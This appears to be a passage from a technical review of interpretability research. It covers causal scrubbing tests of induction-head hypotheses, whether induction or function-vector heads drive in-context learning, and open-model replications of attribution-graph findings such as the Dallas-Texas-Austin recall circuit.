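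For example, suppose a model receives three numbers. Researchers think that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D reports whether either check succeeded. They think that component C and the third number don't matter. If the input is (5, 6, 7), they can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3, but not with its output on (2, 6, 7). They can replace C's output with its output on any input.

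The full procedure makes all the permitted kinds of swap at once. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the same value for whatever the component is thought to compute. It then does the same for the components that feed into that one. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their activations from random inputs. Each path through the model has its own copy of the input, so changing what one component reads doesn't change what another reads. The researchers repeat the procedure for many starting inputs and compare the average loss with the original model's.

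Chan and colleagues prefer random swaps to zeros or averages because they are testing the claim that the activation carries no relevant information, not that the model would work equally well without the component.

A detailed hypothesis about induction could specify what each head's output means. The previous-token head's output at "ley" would then be interchangeable with its output on any text where "urs" is the preceding token. In its main tests, Redwood specified only which paths carry useful information and took everything else from a single unrelated text. Chan and colleagues explain in an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, that a hypothesis of this kind doesn't specify the rule the model follows.

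The result is a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to the baseline. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and it depends on the choice of baseline. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs as its baseline, but the induction experiments use a different one.

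### The standard account scores 35%

The researchers used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns.

They tested the account on web text, but only at positions where induction was likely to help. To choose these, they listed the tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better, on average, than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. They included every position whose token was on the list, even if induction predicted the wrong next token there.

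The intact model's average loss at these positions was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. They used this higher loss as the baseline, so each percentage is the share of the induction heads' 0.053 contribution that a hypothesis preserves, not a share of the whole model's performance.

Next, the researchers tested the three parts of the account separately. For the values, they kept the direct path from each token but replaced the layer-0 heads' outputs with those from the unrelated text, which recovered 90% of the loss. The same restriction on the queries recovered only 51%.

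For the keys, the researchers kept only the previous-token head. To test whether it acts only on the previous token, they let it carry information only from the immediately preceding token and took its attention weights from unrelated text. This recovered 79%.

With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35%. Its loss was about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053), which is closer to the baseline than to the intact model.

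The joint score is much lower because each separate test restricts only one of the induction heads' three inputs. In the queries test, the keys and values still carry all their usual information, including information the standard account leaves out. The joint test removes that extra information from all three inputs. Queries and keys also jointly determine where a head attends, so a slightly wrong query does more harm when the keys are wrong too.

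Multiplying the three separate scores gives 36%, very close to the actual joint score. Adding up their shortfalls of 10, 21 and 49 points would instead give a joint score of 20%. The product is also within two points of the joint score for each of the refined hypotheses below. This is only a pattern in these figures, but it suggests that each restriction removes a roughly constant share of the score the others leave.

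### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for what the standard account had left out. The losses in the last column follow from the joint scores.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Add the average effect of layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
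| 3. Leave four layer-0 heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Replace 3 with a specific claim about three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

The first refinement accounts for the other heads in layer 0, many of which attend partly to their own position and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to use this copy along with the original, so the refined hypothesis lets information about the same tokens reach them through layer 0 as well as directly. It still takes the layer-0 attention weights from the unrelated text, so the induction heads can use only what the layer-0 heads do regardless of context.

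The second refinement lets the queries and keys draw on three tokens. In "Mrs. Durs", the last two tokens, "D" and "urs", both match the earlier "Dursley", which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match of one token. Earlier research had suggested that induction heads do this. Three tokens was the shortest window that captured nearly all the benefit.

The third concerns heads 0.2 and 0.5 and, less clearly, 0.1. These heads often attend to every copy of the current token in the text. For example, when the current token is "Democratic", head 0.2 spreads its attention over all earlier uses of the word. Because each copy starts with the same vector and this model keeps positional information out of the values, the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token.

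Taking the attention weights from another text disrupts this, because the copies of the current token are in different places there and the weights point to unrelated words. The researchers avoided the problem by leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact, which raised the score to 91%.

Although this hypothesis scored higher, it no longer specified what the four heads do. It allowed any information in them to matter, including whatever the researchers had not understood, so they wanted a hypothesis that ruled out more.

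For the fourth refinement, they split the output of each of the three copy-seeking heads into two parts: what the head would write if it attended only to the current token, and the difference between that and its real output. For the queries, they kept the first part and took the second from the unrelated text. They treated the keys as in the second refinement. The joint score fell to 86%, but the hypothesis now included a definite claim about the three heads, and the query score of 97% supports it.

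A further refinement accounted for the previous-token head's exceptions. The head tends to skip the apostrophe in "I've" and attend to "I", and it behaves unusually around some other punctuation and after "a" or "an". When the researchers took its attention weights only from positions of the same broad kind, typical or atypical, the joint score rose to 89%.

These results contradict some parts of the standard account more than others. The first refinement added 27 points without changing which tokens the induction heads use, and the fourth added 10 to the second in much the same way. So at least 37 of the 51 points between the standard account and the fourth refinement concern additional routes for information that the account already included. The other 14 came from using more tokens. (The exact split might change if the researchers had made the refinements in a different order.)

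Redwood's researchers describe the standard account as "quite incorrect" for these heads, but the result did not surprise them. It did not surprise some of the Anthropic researchers behind the induction-heads work either. When Redwood described the experiment and asked them to guess the scores, they were roughly right, so they evidently did not think the simple account was complete.

The standard account is better described as incomplete than wrong. The test confirms that the induction heads matter and that the previous-token head supplies much of the input their keys depend on, but it shows that the account's three paths are not enough. The result applies only to Redwood's model, which was not the one that Elhage and colleagues had analysed. It is therefore evidence against the minimal account as a general description of induction heads, but it can't show how well that account fits Anthropic's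 model.

### A second job for head 1.5

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, used path patching to study what appears to be the same model. They made the test harder in two ways. They included all of the first 300 tokens in each of 100,000 web texts, whether or not induction was likely to help. They also took the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging, so gains and losses couldn't cancel out.

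By this measure, the standard account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because the tokens and the measure are both different. The test of the keys was also more lenient this time, since the previous-token head could draw on any earlier token. (The joint score was well above the product of the three separate ones, so the pattern in the first set of results doesn't carry over.)

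The first refinements were similar to those of 2022. Adding the indirect routes through layer 0 raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The hypothesis then contained every path that should matter for induction, but still left nearly half of the heads' behavior unexplained.

To find out why, the researchers looked at individual words where the restricted model did worse than the original. Many had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport" or the first part of the surname "Batiste", and induction didn't explain why they should come next. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means it attends to earlier tokens that tend to be repeated, whatever the current token is, and makes the model more likely to predict them again.

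Parroting depends on the token at the position the head reads from. In the standard account, the keys contain information only about the token before that one. Allowing the token itself to affect the keys of head 1.5 raised the score to 73.5%.

They also tested the hypothesis without parroting on two subsets of the data. It explained about 76% of the effect where induction was useful and about 46% where repeating any earlier token was useful. These percentages are calculated from the errors listed in the paper, but are approximate because the errors listed for the full dataset give 44% rather than the reported 55.2%.

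The difference between the subsets suggests that head 1.5 copies tokens both with and without a matching sequence. The label "induction head" accurately describes only part of what it does. Redwood's first test focused on positions where induction was likely to help, which would have made the head's other copying harder to notice.

### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on small artificial computations whose workings are known in advance. Some results are encouraging. One computation adds four digits in a fixed order, and Scheurer and colleagues tested all 24 orders as hypotheses about it. The correct order gave zero error, as did an equivalent one that only swapped the first two digits. Generally, the more steps a hypothesis got wrong, the larger the error.

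In other cases, a false hypothesis got a perfect score. Suppose the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The model always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher wrongly claims that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. The model's output is now random, but it is still right half the time. Its average loss hasn't changed, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

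The same thing can happen with a model that does better than chance. In another example, a model adds up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 in half of all cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and increases it to 4 in a quarter, so the average error is still 2.

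Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, and they expect it to be more common when a model performs poorly, because random swaps then have more room to improve its answers. They make no claim about how often it happens in trained networks. But the 2023 retest found at least one case where restricting the induction heads improved a prediction. One article mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction. The restricted model is worse at induction, so it assigns less probability to "Folk" and has a lower loss on "Jazz". In an average over many tokens, gains like this would hide some of the damage to other predictions.

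The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a false hypothesis that makes a model look much better than it is. The model plays a guessing game with easy and hard rounds and has no way of working out the answers. It guesses in easy rounds, where a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, where a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, it says "I don't know" and scores nothing. The false hypothesis is that the model knows the answers to the hard questions. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing treats a hard question as interchangeable with an easy one for which the model happened to guess the same answer. Half of the "I don't know" responses turn into correct answers, and the average score rises from 0.25 points per round to about 2.6.

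Errors that cancel out can inflate a score, which casts more doubt on the 86% than on the 35%. If this happened in Redwood's test of the standard account, the restricted model probably matches the original even less well than 35% suggests. Cancellation may also account for part of the refined hypotheses' higher scores. The 2023 retest, which prevents cancellation between tokens, still showed a large improvement from the standard account to the final version, so the improvement can't be merely an artefact of averaging.

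A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list, where the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" gets a perfect score whichever sorting method the program uses. A researcher with a particular method in mind might mistake that score for confirmation of the method. A researcher who co-wrote *Causal scrubbing* replied that the test can distinguish between sorting methods if the hypothesis spells out the intermediate steps. Redwood's induction hypotheses mostly list paths without spelling out what happens along them, so even a score of 100% would not have shown what each head computes.

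Like the faithfulness test, these scores measure only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a majority vote among identical components determines the output, a hypothesis that includes just over half of them would score 100%.

### What does 35% mean?

One author later wrote in the comments on *Causal scrubbing* that he had made a substantial mistake in assuming he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. He took much lower scores as a sign that the explanations were only partly correct, but he didn't know whether such explanations were useful or almost worthless. He proposed judging them by what people could do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

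Redwood's other experiment shows that these scores can be misleading. It tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, compared with 35% in the induction experiment, but the loss was still 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the actual proportion in the data, would have a loss of 0.573.

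The bracket model's score of 72% is high because the baseline is so bad. The model is very confident, so shuffling the correct answers produces a very large loss, and a hypothesis can improve on that a great deal while still predicting badly. The induction experiments use a baseline in which the rest of the model works normally. The gap between 72% on brackets and 35% on induction therefore doesn't show that Redwood understood the bracket model twice as well as it understood induction.

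One of several suggested ways to make the test stricter is to compare the original and scrubbed models on every input, as Scheurer and colleagues recommend. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing full outputs but preferred the average loss. Part of a model's output may be noise, and comparing every output would penalise a hypothesis for failing to explain the noise.

Even if the outputs matched, a hypothesis could still omit components that cancel each other out, as an author acknowledges in a comment on the appendix.

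The appendix proposes an adversarial check, in which an opponent adds details to the hypothesis. If an added detail greatly changes the predicted loss, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would catch the false hypothesis about the guessing game, for example. But the method lets researchers rewrite a model's computation in any equivalent form before testing it, so the opponent might choose a form that can't be combined with the original one. Chan and colleagues had no solution for this, and in an earlier draft they called the freedom to rewrite the model one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

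Causal scrubbing can also be slow, since the number of paths may grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as one of two popular ways to test whether a circuit causes a behaviour.

Few circuits may meet that standard. A researcher who co-wrote *Causal scrubbing* later commented that no one had ever produced a highly faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He said the negative results had helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability, and that he was glad it stopped. Another commenter disagreed with his view that the method had led to little further work.

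*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to make the problem easier by training models in which most weights are zero, so that each component has few connections. Its circuits pass a test based on mean ablation, but they are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. In early experiments, satisfying even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing the mean-ablation test.

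## Do induction heads account for in-context learning?

Redwood's scrubbing experiments tested how induction heads find the token they copy. How much a model depends on those heads is a separate question, because removing a well-understood head may change almost nothing, and researchers can show that a model depends on a head without knowing what it computes. The best-known claim about the importance of induction heads is that they are responsible for most in-context learning.

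### The hypothesis and its evidence

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic suggest that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They describe their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and their six arguments as a circumstantial case.

The first argument is that models abruptly got better at using earlier text in the same period that induction heads formed, early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, did not improve much. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head's keys could include the preceding token, which lets a single layer do induction. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

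They also ablated heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where they relied mostly on correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, for instance, they found heads that copy random sequences but also help with translation or match abstract patterns. They rated their strongest evidence as follows:

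| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They added that the case is stronger for when induction heads form than for the end of training, because a model's methods could change while its score stays the same.

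Later papers often drop these qualifications. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes the 2022 paper as arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in transformers. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), the 2022 paper showed that ablating induction heads removes most in-context learning. This is true only of the small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, limits the causal result to the attention-only model.

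### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes later in a text:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The model's loss was lower on the 500th token than on the 50th, and this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 when induction heads formed, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

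Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model has to do the same task on a new case. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Researchers usually measure few-shot learning by accuracy. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks are selected, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

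Literal induction is not enough for the capitals task, because an induction head at the last colon would copy what followed an earlier colon. The output would be an earlier answer, "Athens" or "Beijing".

### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads seem to matter more for such tasks than induction heads do. They carry a representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital". Researchers can add up these heads' average outputs on one task, insert the resulting vector into a prompt that doesn't demonstrate the task, and often get the model to perform it.

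In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how strongly the head shows an induction head's usual attention pattern on repeated random sequences. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples, and measured how much the replacement helped the model predict the right answer.

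In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of the top 1–20% of heads of each kind with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads in this way lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. They suspected that heads with both properties caused this remaining effect, so they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction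 heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing only partly corrects for this. The small effect of removing induction heads is therefore the more informative result.

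The ranking reversed when the measure was token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues reported for small models, but the two studies used different models and ablation methods.

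### Why the measures disagree

The measures can rank heads differently. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. Removing one group of heads raises both losses by 0.3, which leaves the difference at 0.4. Removing another group raises the losses by only 0.05 and 0.25, which halves the difference to 0.2. Measured by the difference, only the second group matters, even though removing the first group raises the loss more at both tokens.

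In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters: a standard one, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more.

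Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage from removing 9% of the heads at each position in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing at later positions. In the standard model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads, even for late tokens. Token-loss difference misses much of their contribution because they also help with early tokens.

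The two unusual models relied more on induction heads for both measures, so the importance of these heads depends on how a model was built as well as on its size.

The few-shot results count against the common reading that large models rely on induction heads to learn tasks from examples. They don't refute the claim Olsson and colleagues made, because that claim defined in-context learning by the loss measure. Even on that measure, evidence that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the improvement.

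### Large effects on few-shot accuracy

The choice of measure can't explain every disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also measured few-shot accuracy, but found that induction heads mattered a great deal. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

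In one task, models had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing 1% of its heads (about ten) reduced its accuracy to 59.7% if they were induction heads, and to 85.9% if they were random heads from the same layers. Removing 1% of the heads in InternLM2-20B reduced its accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4% for induction heads and to 86.9% for random ones.

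Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. When the task was to judge whether sentences are subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

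These results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, who also found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but not when they spared the function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two types, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads.

A more direct test of the induction mechanism left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. In the letter task, this lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing the heads did. But it also stopped the heads from attending to the labels in the examples, which function-vector heads may need to do too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that the heads supporting the right answer give 34–52% of their attention to those labels. If a head performs both induction and the function-vector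 role, blocking its attention to the labels may disrupt both.

The tasks differ too. In the letter task, the right answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both appear in the examples, so a head could solve it by finding a similar example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that includes many tasks whose answers need not appear in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova say their experiments can't rule out other mechanisms.

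### When several heads share the work

Ablations can also understate the role of induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then repeated one of them. The labels were random, so the model had to copy the right one from the prompt rather than memorise it.

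Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with all the others in its layer switched off. The induction heads' contributions add up to more than the task requires, so someone who removed one head at a time might conclude that induction hardly mattered, even though the model depends on it entirely.

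Weak results from single-head ablations are hard to interpret because other induction heads may compensate for the one removed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes removing the top induction head from eight small open models and measuring how well they completed copied sequences. The effect was clear in three of them but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, where the remaining induction heads may have been enough to do the copying. Redundancy is a less likely explanation for Yin and Steinhardt's results, because they removed up to a fifth of all heads.

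Singh and colleagues also investigated why induction appears so suddenly. A model has to learn to record the previous token, match the current token to that record, and copy the result. When the researchers fixed the other steps in their finished state from the start of training, matching and copying each developed much more smoothly. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and copying took longer when there were more labels. The sudden improvement can therefore come from gradual changes that are useful only in combination.

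### Training a model to copy less

Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in learning, even if a finished model relies on other heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but that no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

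Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether induction heads account for in-context learning by training two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token that the model could predict by continuing a pair of tokens seen earlier. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text, so ignoring them greatly reduced the training pressure to learn induction. By the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than the normal model at continuing repeated random sequences, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker.

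The copying-averse model did almost as well as the normal model on few-shot tasks that ask for something other than a copy of the input, averaging 19.5% across 34 tasks compared with 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that had the same answer as the test question, the copying-averse model did better than the normal model, scoring 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

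On three sentence-level tasks, the normal model scored 39.2% when the right answer could appear in the examples and 4.7% when it could not. The other model scored 9.4% and 18.1%, respectively. Induction may therefore matter a lot for few-shot tasks whose answers can be copied from the prompt, such as those Crosbie and Shutova used, and much less for other few-shot tasks.

Token-loss difference was misleading for the copying-averse model, because it got worse during training while the model's few-shot ability developed. For the normal model, the sudden rise in this measure disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction can't predict. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed probably reflects copying more than in-context learning in general.

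This result weakens the case that a burst of induction-head formation must precede in-context learning, but it doesn't settle whether induction heads are necessary for it. The altered model still had some induction heads, and it also formed function-vector heads, which may have developed from induction heads.

### Are the two kinds of head really separate?

The answer also depends on what counts as induction. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their literal copying but suggested that the same heads also do a "fuzzy" version, in which the tokens only have to be similar. Yin and Steinhardt tested the importance of heads that copy literally. A head that scores poorly on random tokens could still do something like induction with abstract patterns.

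*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives some support to this possibility. It cites an earlier finding that function-vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction" heads, which continue a pattern such as ABA regardless of the tokens in it. In the open model Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. Ablating seven symbolic induction heads then reduced accuracy on ABA to 65% but left accuracy on ABB unchanged. The vector seems to substitute for these heads completely on ABB and partly on ABA.

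Function-vector heads may not be a single kind either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* describes candidate function-vector heads, called "cancellers", that work against the right answer. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on two rule-learning tasks in three Pythia models. In the smallest model, on one of these tasks, removing the cancellers and removing the heads that support the right answer had opposite effects of similar size on the model's preference for that answer. Removing both groups together left the preference almost unchanged, so testing the heads only as one group would have made them look unimportant.

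## Do attribution-graph findings on recall and arithmetic hold on open models?

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private, other groups have rebuilt Anthropic's attribution-graph method and applied it to open models.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced one version, a library called circuit-tracer, two months after the original papers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during an Anthropic fellowship, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, who had co-written the original papers. Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, added an interface for making graphs without writing code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library called Attribute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote a third version for its own research and described it in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

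In a joint report published in August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from all these groups and Google DeepMind concluded that the replications had reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, with some gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. The mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. In many cases, transcoder errors prevented the researchers from tracing the important circuits at all. Several of the original authors helped write the report, so it is not an outside audit, but EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code.

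One of the clearer successes is the replication of Anthropic's finding that its models use separate features for a concept and for the language of the answer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, looked for the same separation in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave it the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found distinct groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

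### Error nodes and the replacement score

The correction terms for a transcoder's errors appear in an attribution graph as error nodes. An error node can influence later features, but nobody can interpret it and it has no inputs, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further.

In an extreme example from Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues asked for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features.

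The replacement score measures how much of a graph's influence on the output starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. To calculate it, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct connections, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G. All of F's input comes from tokens, but half of G's comes from an error node. Tokens then account for 60% + 20% of the influence, and the replacement score is 0.8.

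Errors compound along a path, so longer paths lower the score. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of per-layer transcoders, each replacing a single MLP layer, scored 0.37. The two graphs were almost equal on completeness (0.80 and 0.78), a more lenient measure of how much of each node's immediate input comes from something other than errors. Path length probably explains most of the gap in scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If every step lost a fifth of the influence, 60% would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

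Open transcoders can get high replacement scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training them, reports about 0.8 on both GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. But a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to the model. When Lindsey and colleagues retrained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the KL divergence between the two improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

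### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's study of Haiku included the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. Hanna and colleagues recount that the attribution graph contained a Texas step, and that interventions suggested this step determined which state's capital the model named.

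Lindsey and colleagues report a similar result for Gemma-2 2B on "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model activates features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also has direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Both routes can contribute to the same answer, so the shortcuts don't contradict the claim of a Texas step. However, a correct answer from Gemma doesn't necessarily come from two-step reasoning, and the joint report doesn't quantify each route's contribution.

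Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas step by replacing it with another state. They made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found features for California. Then they ran the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to 10 times their original values. They restricted the change to layers 16 to 21, which were late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%. (The paper gives one wording of the Dallas prompt in its text and another above the chart of these results.)

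This is good evidence that Gemma can use a representation of the state to choose a capital. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally does so, because the intervention pushed the features far beyond their usual values. It also provides little evidence about the shortcuts. Suppressing the Texas features without adding the California ones would have shown more directly how much support for "Austin" remains without the intermediate step.

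Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested Gemma-2 2B on many more states. Their method measures how each feature in a graph responds to a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and uses the responses to sort features into labelled groups. For the Dallas prompt, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human-labelled version on Neuronpedia uses 21 features in five groups. When only the grouped features count as explained, the automatic version has a replacement score of 0.53 and the human one 0.30, so even the automatic version leaves almost half of the influence outside the named groups.

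They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the other 49 states, by suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying those from the Dallas graph. This is how often each choice of features worked:

| Features | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatically labelled groups | 40 |
| Human-labelled groups for Dallas | 38 |
| Most influential features, ignoring labels | 6 |
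| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the answer. But Birardi and Paulo could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, and they counted a swap as successful if any of the seven variants worked. They also searched for a better strength when the default failed. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" could produce that answer without an intermediate Texas step, so some of the 40 successes may not reflect two-step recall.

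Across all 2,450 pairs of different states, the swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time. The method also worked for naming the author of the book in which a character appears (77.8%), but less well for the founder of the company behind a product (41.7%) and the first name of a painting's artist (18.9%). Random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on any of the four tasks. Some of the failures may reflect gaps in Gemma's knowledge. Nevada and Maine, for example, rarely worked as targets, and Birardi and Paulo suspect this is because the model often fails to name their capitals even without a swap.

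### A war that began in 1711

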